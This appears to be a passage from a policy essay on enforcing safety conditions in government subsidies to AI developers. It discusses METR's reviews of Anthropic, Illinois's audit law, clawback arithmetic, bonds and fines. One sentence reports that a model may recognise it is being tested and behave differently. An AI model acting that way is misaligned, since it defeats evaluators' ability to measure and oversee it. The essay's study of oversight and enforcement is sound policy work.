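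METR had much more access when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. That concern is reasonable, but a government may have to prove its case in court to recover $500 million, so the funding contract would need to let officials and judges see confidential evidence. Even then, they might disagree about what it meant, since METR found that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

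Testing the model directly doesn't always settle the matter either. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. A condition that prohibits releasing a model with a certain dangerous ability depends on being able to show such a limit. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem that OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses as "eval-awareness".

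Outside reviewers can still catch mistakes. METR (2026) found in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The mistake was similar to those auditors found in job reports, and as easy to correct. METR's other criticisms were mostly about the report's reasoning. It agreed that the risk was very low, but relied partly on its own tests because it thought the report's evidence was inadequate.

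Giving reviewers access also creates a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models in March and had probed its systems in May in a failed attempt to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An inspector with access to a developer's model weights would be a more attractive target, so a condition meant to prevent theft would have to cover the inspector's security too.

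### Who would do the checking?

From January 2028, Illinois will require some AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of such models, and must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law and explain every deviation. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

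A government could use these audits to help enforce a subsidy condition, but they cover the developer's duties under the Illinois law, not those under its funding contract. One duty under the law is to follow a safety framework that the developer writes itself and can later change, as long as it publishes any material change with a justification.

Developers do change their safety policies. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reports a critic's complaint that Anthropic's latest safety policy dropped earlier commitments to slow or stop development if the company could not show that the risks were under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility. If a subsidy had only required Anthropic to follow its own policy, the company could have relaxed the condition without asking the government. A funding contract could avoid this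 by fixing the policy as it stood at signing and requiring the government's consent to changes.

The auditors may also lack independence, because the developer hires them, just as Foxconn chose the accounting firm that checked its figures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law includes detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. While the bill was in committee, Republican senator John Curran complained that it would have let his next-door neighbour be an auditor. Lawmakers then clarified who could do the work, CNHI reported.

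There may also be too few qualified people. In September 2026 Amodei promised METR or a similar group the same kind of access as employees, and compared the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the comparison is wrong. METR has only about 35 employees, and it discloses that some have close social ties to people at AI companies. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank cannot send them away.

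METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that it can judge independently despite these ties. But Gyges is right that METR cannot make Anthropic act. A government funder would have some power over a developer if its payments depended on an auditor's findings. The developer would then have more reason to look for a lenient auditor, so the government should choose and pay the auditor itself.

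### From uncertain evidence to repayment

If a job is clearly defined, a company that has created 450 of the 500 jobs it promised is 50 short. It is much harder to judge whether a developer has "substantially complied" with a safety duty. Ninia Linero, who represents the industry group TechNet, objected that the Illinois audits would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations".

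METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports that objection. METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, contrary to Anthropic's assessment. If a subsidy had depended on that threshold, the government and the company could have disagreed in good faith about whether there was a breach.

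A contract can avoid some disputes by requiring specific actions, such as running a named test before release or admitting an inspector within a day. But a developer could comply and still release a dangerous model, much as some European companies kept their subsidised machines but not the jobs.

Deciding to enforce may be harder too. Everyone in a town can see an empty factory, but a skipped test usually has no visible victim, so an official who demands the money back may seem pedantic, and one who ignores the breach will probably face no consequences. The public might demand enforcement after a serious accident, but that would be too late to prevent the harm.

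The government could find it especially hard to collect from a young company whose main asset is its model. Fisker's collateral was worth little when the company failed. With an AI developer, the government might have to avoid selling the most valuable collateral, the model weights, because a poorly secured model could end up with an even less careful owner. Computer hardware would be safer to sell, but the developer may be renting it from another company.

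### What repayment cannot repair

If a company creates 400 of the 500 jobs it promised and returns a fifth of its subsidy, the public has paid only for the jobs it got. But repayment can't undo the theft of a model, because the thief still has a copy. The repayment may also be small compared with the harm. The Illinois law addresses catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. Full repayment of a $500 million subsidy would cover less than half of any property damage above that threshold. Enforcement is therefore most useful before a developer trains or releases a model.

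A safety duty also has to last as long as anyone uses the model, while most job conditions end on a known date. Illinois requires developers to keep each audit report for the life of the model plus five years, which could be longer than many subsidy contracts last. A contract should also cover later models built from the subsidised one, or the developer could escape the condition by releasing a new version. If the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer control who uses them, so the most important checks have to come before publication.

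Finally, the subsidy may be small compared with the developer's private funding. The critic's list that Mowshowitz discusses includes $500 billion of deals by Anthropic for computing power. A subsidy of $500 million would be 0.1 percent of that. The same subsidy could decide whether a new company with few investors trained a large model, so the threat of losing it would matter much more to that company.

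### A subsidy paid in five instalments

The earlier formula for a company's expected loss from a breach shows how quickly a safety condition can lose its force:

L = p(a·W + b·r·P)

Suppose a government pays a developer $500 million in five equal instalments. After each payment, the developer faces a new safety duty that costs $60 million. The government has a 50 percent chance of detecting a breach (p = 0.5). If it does, it has an 80 percent chance of withholding the money it has not yet paid (a = 0.8) and a 40 percent chance of demanding repayment of the rest (b = 0.4), of which it collects half (r = 0.5). All these values are invented. After the first instalment,

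L = 0.5 × (0.8 × $400 million + 0.4 × 0.5 × $100 million) = $170 million

| Instalments paid | Still unpaid, W ($m) | Already paid, P ($m) | Expected loss, L ($m) | Does the $60m duty bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 170 | Yes |
| 2 | 300 | 200 | 140 | Yes |
| 3 | 200 | 300 | 110 | Yes |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 80 | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | 500 | 50 | No |

A developer that considered only the money would carry out the first four duties and skip the fifth. The government would still formally be entitled to claw back the whole subsidy, but the developer's expected loss would be $10 million less than the cost of complying.

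The result depends heavily on detection. If the government had only a 10 percent chance of noticing a breach, the condition would not bind even before the first payment:

L = 0.1 × 0.8 × $500 million = $40 million

Delaying payment does little to enforce a condition that nobody can check. If the chance of detection were above 60 percent, however, the fifth duty would bind without any other change.

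A large laboratory may also lose much more by complying. If a safety test delayed a major release and cost the laboratory $1 billion in sales, skipping the test would still be cheaper, even if the laboratory were certain to be caught and had to repay a $500 million subsidy in full. A new company might lose much less from a delay, but it might also have spent the subsidy by the time the government asked for it back.

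### Making the last duty bind

The simplest remedy is to hold back part of the final instalment. If the government keeps back H million dollars, the expected loss in millions is

L = 50 + 0.3H

It exceeds $60 million once the government holds back a little over $33 million. This is only about 7 percent of the subsidy, but the amount rises quickly with the cost of the duty. A $100 million duty would require holding back about $167 million, which a young company might need to train its model. The government must also pay the money eventually, and after that the duty no longer binds.

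Under a bond, a bank or insurer promises to pay the government if the developer breaches its duty and can't repay the subsidy. That promise can last beyond the final instalment. If the bond covered the full debt, r would rise from 0.5 to 1, and the expected loss after the final instalment would double to $100 million. But the issuer would charge for the risk and might ask for collateral, which start-ups are least able to provide. The issuer would also have a reason to deny that a breach had occurred, and breaches of safety duties are easy to dispute.

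A parent company's guarantee may be cheaper, but it is worth nothing if the parent fails too. Foxconn's guarantee to Mount Pleasant was easy to enforce because the village could calculate the debt from property values. A safety guarantee would also need a debt that is easy to calculate, such as a fixed sum for each missed test.

Instead of cash, the government could provide support that it can switch off, such as computing time, as South Korea did in its contest for home-grown models. With the values in the example, the threat of a cut-off would outweigh a $60 million duty as long as the developer still expected more than $150 million of support:

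0.5 × 0.8 × $150 million = $60 million

The threat to cut off public computing weakens once the developer has trained its model and can run it on someone else's computers. If private computing is readily available, the developer loses only the difference in price. A cut-off could also disrupt public services that use the model, which would make officials reluctant to carry it out.

A regulator whose powers don't depend on the subsidy can still enforce safety rules after the last instalment is paid. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the laws in Illinois, California and New York effectively cover every major developer in the world. But the Illinois penalties are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a first violation had a 50 percent chance of being detected and always drew the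 maximum fine, the expected fine would be only $500,000. Audits and bad publicity may deter developers more than the fines do.

The European Union's AI Act sets a maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover, so a developer with turnover of $10 billion could owe $300 million. If the chance of detection were 50 percent and the chance of the full fine after detection were 80 percent (again, invented values), the expected loss would be $120 million, twice the cost of the duty in the example.

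A regulator can still lose its powers if the law changes. Illinois passed its law despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft of a federal bill by Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law while adding some federal rules. A contract can supplement regulation by giving the government rights that survive a change in the law, but a new administration can give those rights up, as it did in Intel's amended contract.

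The last remedy is to reduce officials' discretion with automatic penalties. If these raised the chance that the government demanded repayment from 40 to 90 percent, the expected loss after the last instalment would rise to

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × $500 million = $112.5 million

Automatic penalties work best for simple facts, such as a missing audit report or a refused inspection. A developer could avoid these penalties by filing every document on time while neglecting the safety work. Officials could also amend the contract before a penalty applied. Publishing each amendment with the reasons for it would let outsiders see such changes, although publicity did not stop Wisconsin from setting a target for Foxconn after the year it covered had ended.

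### Could strict conditions make AI less safe?

Heavy penalties could discourage developers from looking for problems or admitting them. In the example, a developer that reports its own breach after the last payment makes detection certain, so its expected loss is

0.4 × 0.5 × $500 million = $100 million

If a developer stays silent, its expected loss is only $50 million. Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing material for outside reviewers, and a developer facing a large clawback might have preferred not to prepare that material.

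One answer is to penalise concealing a breach more than the breach itself. If a developer that reported a breach promptly owed only a quarter of the usual repayment, its expected loss would fall to $25 million, less than it would expect to lose by concealing the breach. But $25 million is also less than the $60 million cost of the duty, so a developer could save money by deliberately skipping a test and then reporting it. The discount should therefore apply to accidents, not to deliberately skipped tests. Protecting employees who report breaches can help too. Illinois bans retaliation against them and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting process.

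Developers might also refuse support with strict conditions. Those with the most private money, and probably the most capable models, can most easily refuse, so the conditions would bind smaller companies but not the largest laboratories. Governments could make refusal less likely by offering things that are harder to buy privately, such as federal land or faster permits. But a safety duty that ought to apply to every developer belongs in regulation, which a company can't avoid by turning down a grant.

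Amodei's argument for flexibility also has some force. Safety tests can become outdated quickly, as METR found when its hardest tasks could not show the limits of Claude Mythos 5. A contract that required the same test for ten years could waste money on a test that had become useless. The contract should allow a replacement, but only if an independent technical body agrees that the new test is at least as demanding. Otherwise a developer could ask for an easier test whenever it expected to fail.

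Even a well-drafted condition may go unenforced if the government wants the developer to succeed as a national champion. Officials might fear falling behind another country, or depend on the company's models for defence, as Greece depended on its shipyard. Funding several developers would make it easier to penalise one, as South Korea did with Naver. An independent regulator could make it harder to excuse breaches quietly, but a legislature determined to protect the developer could still change the regulator's powers.
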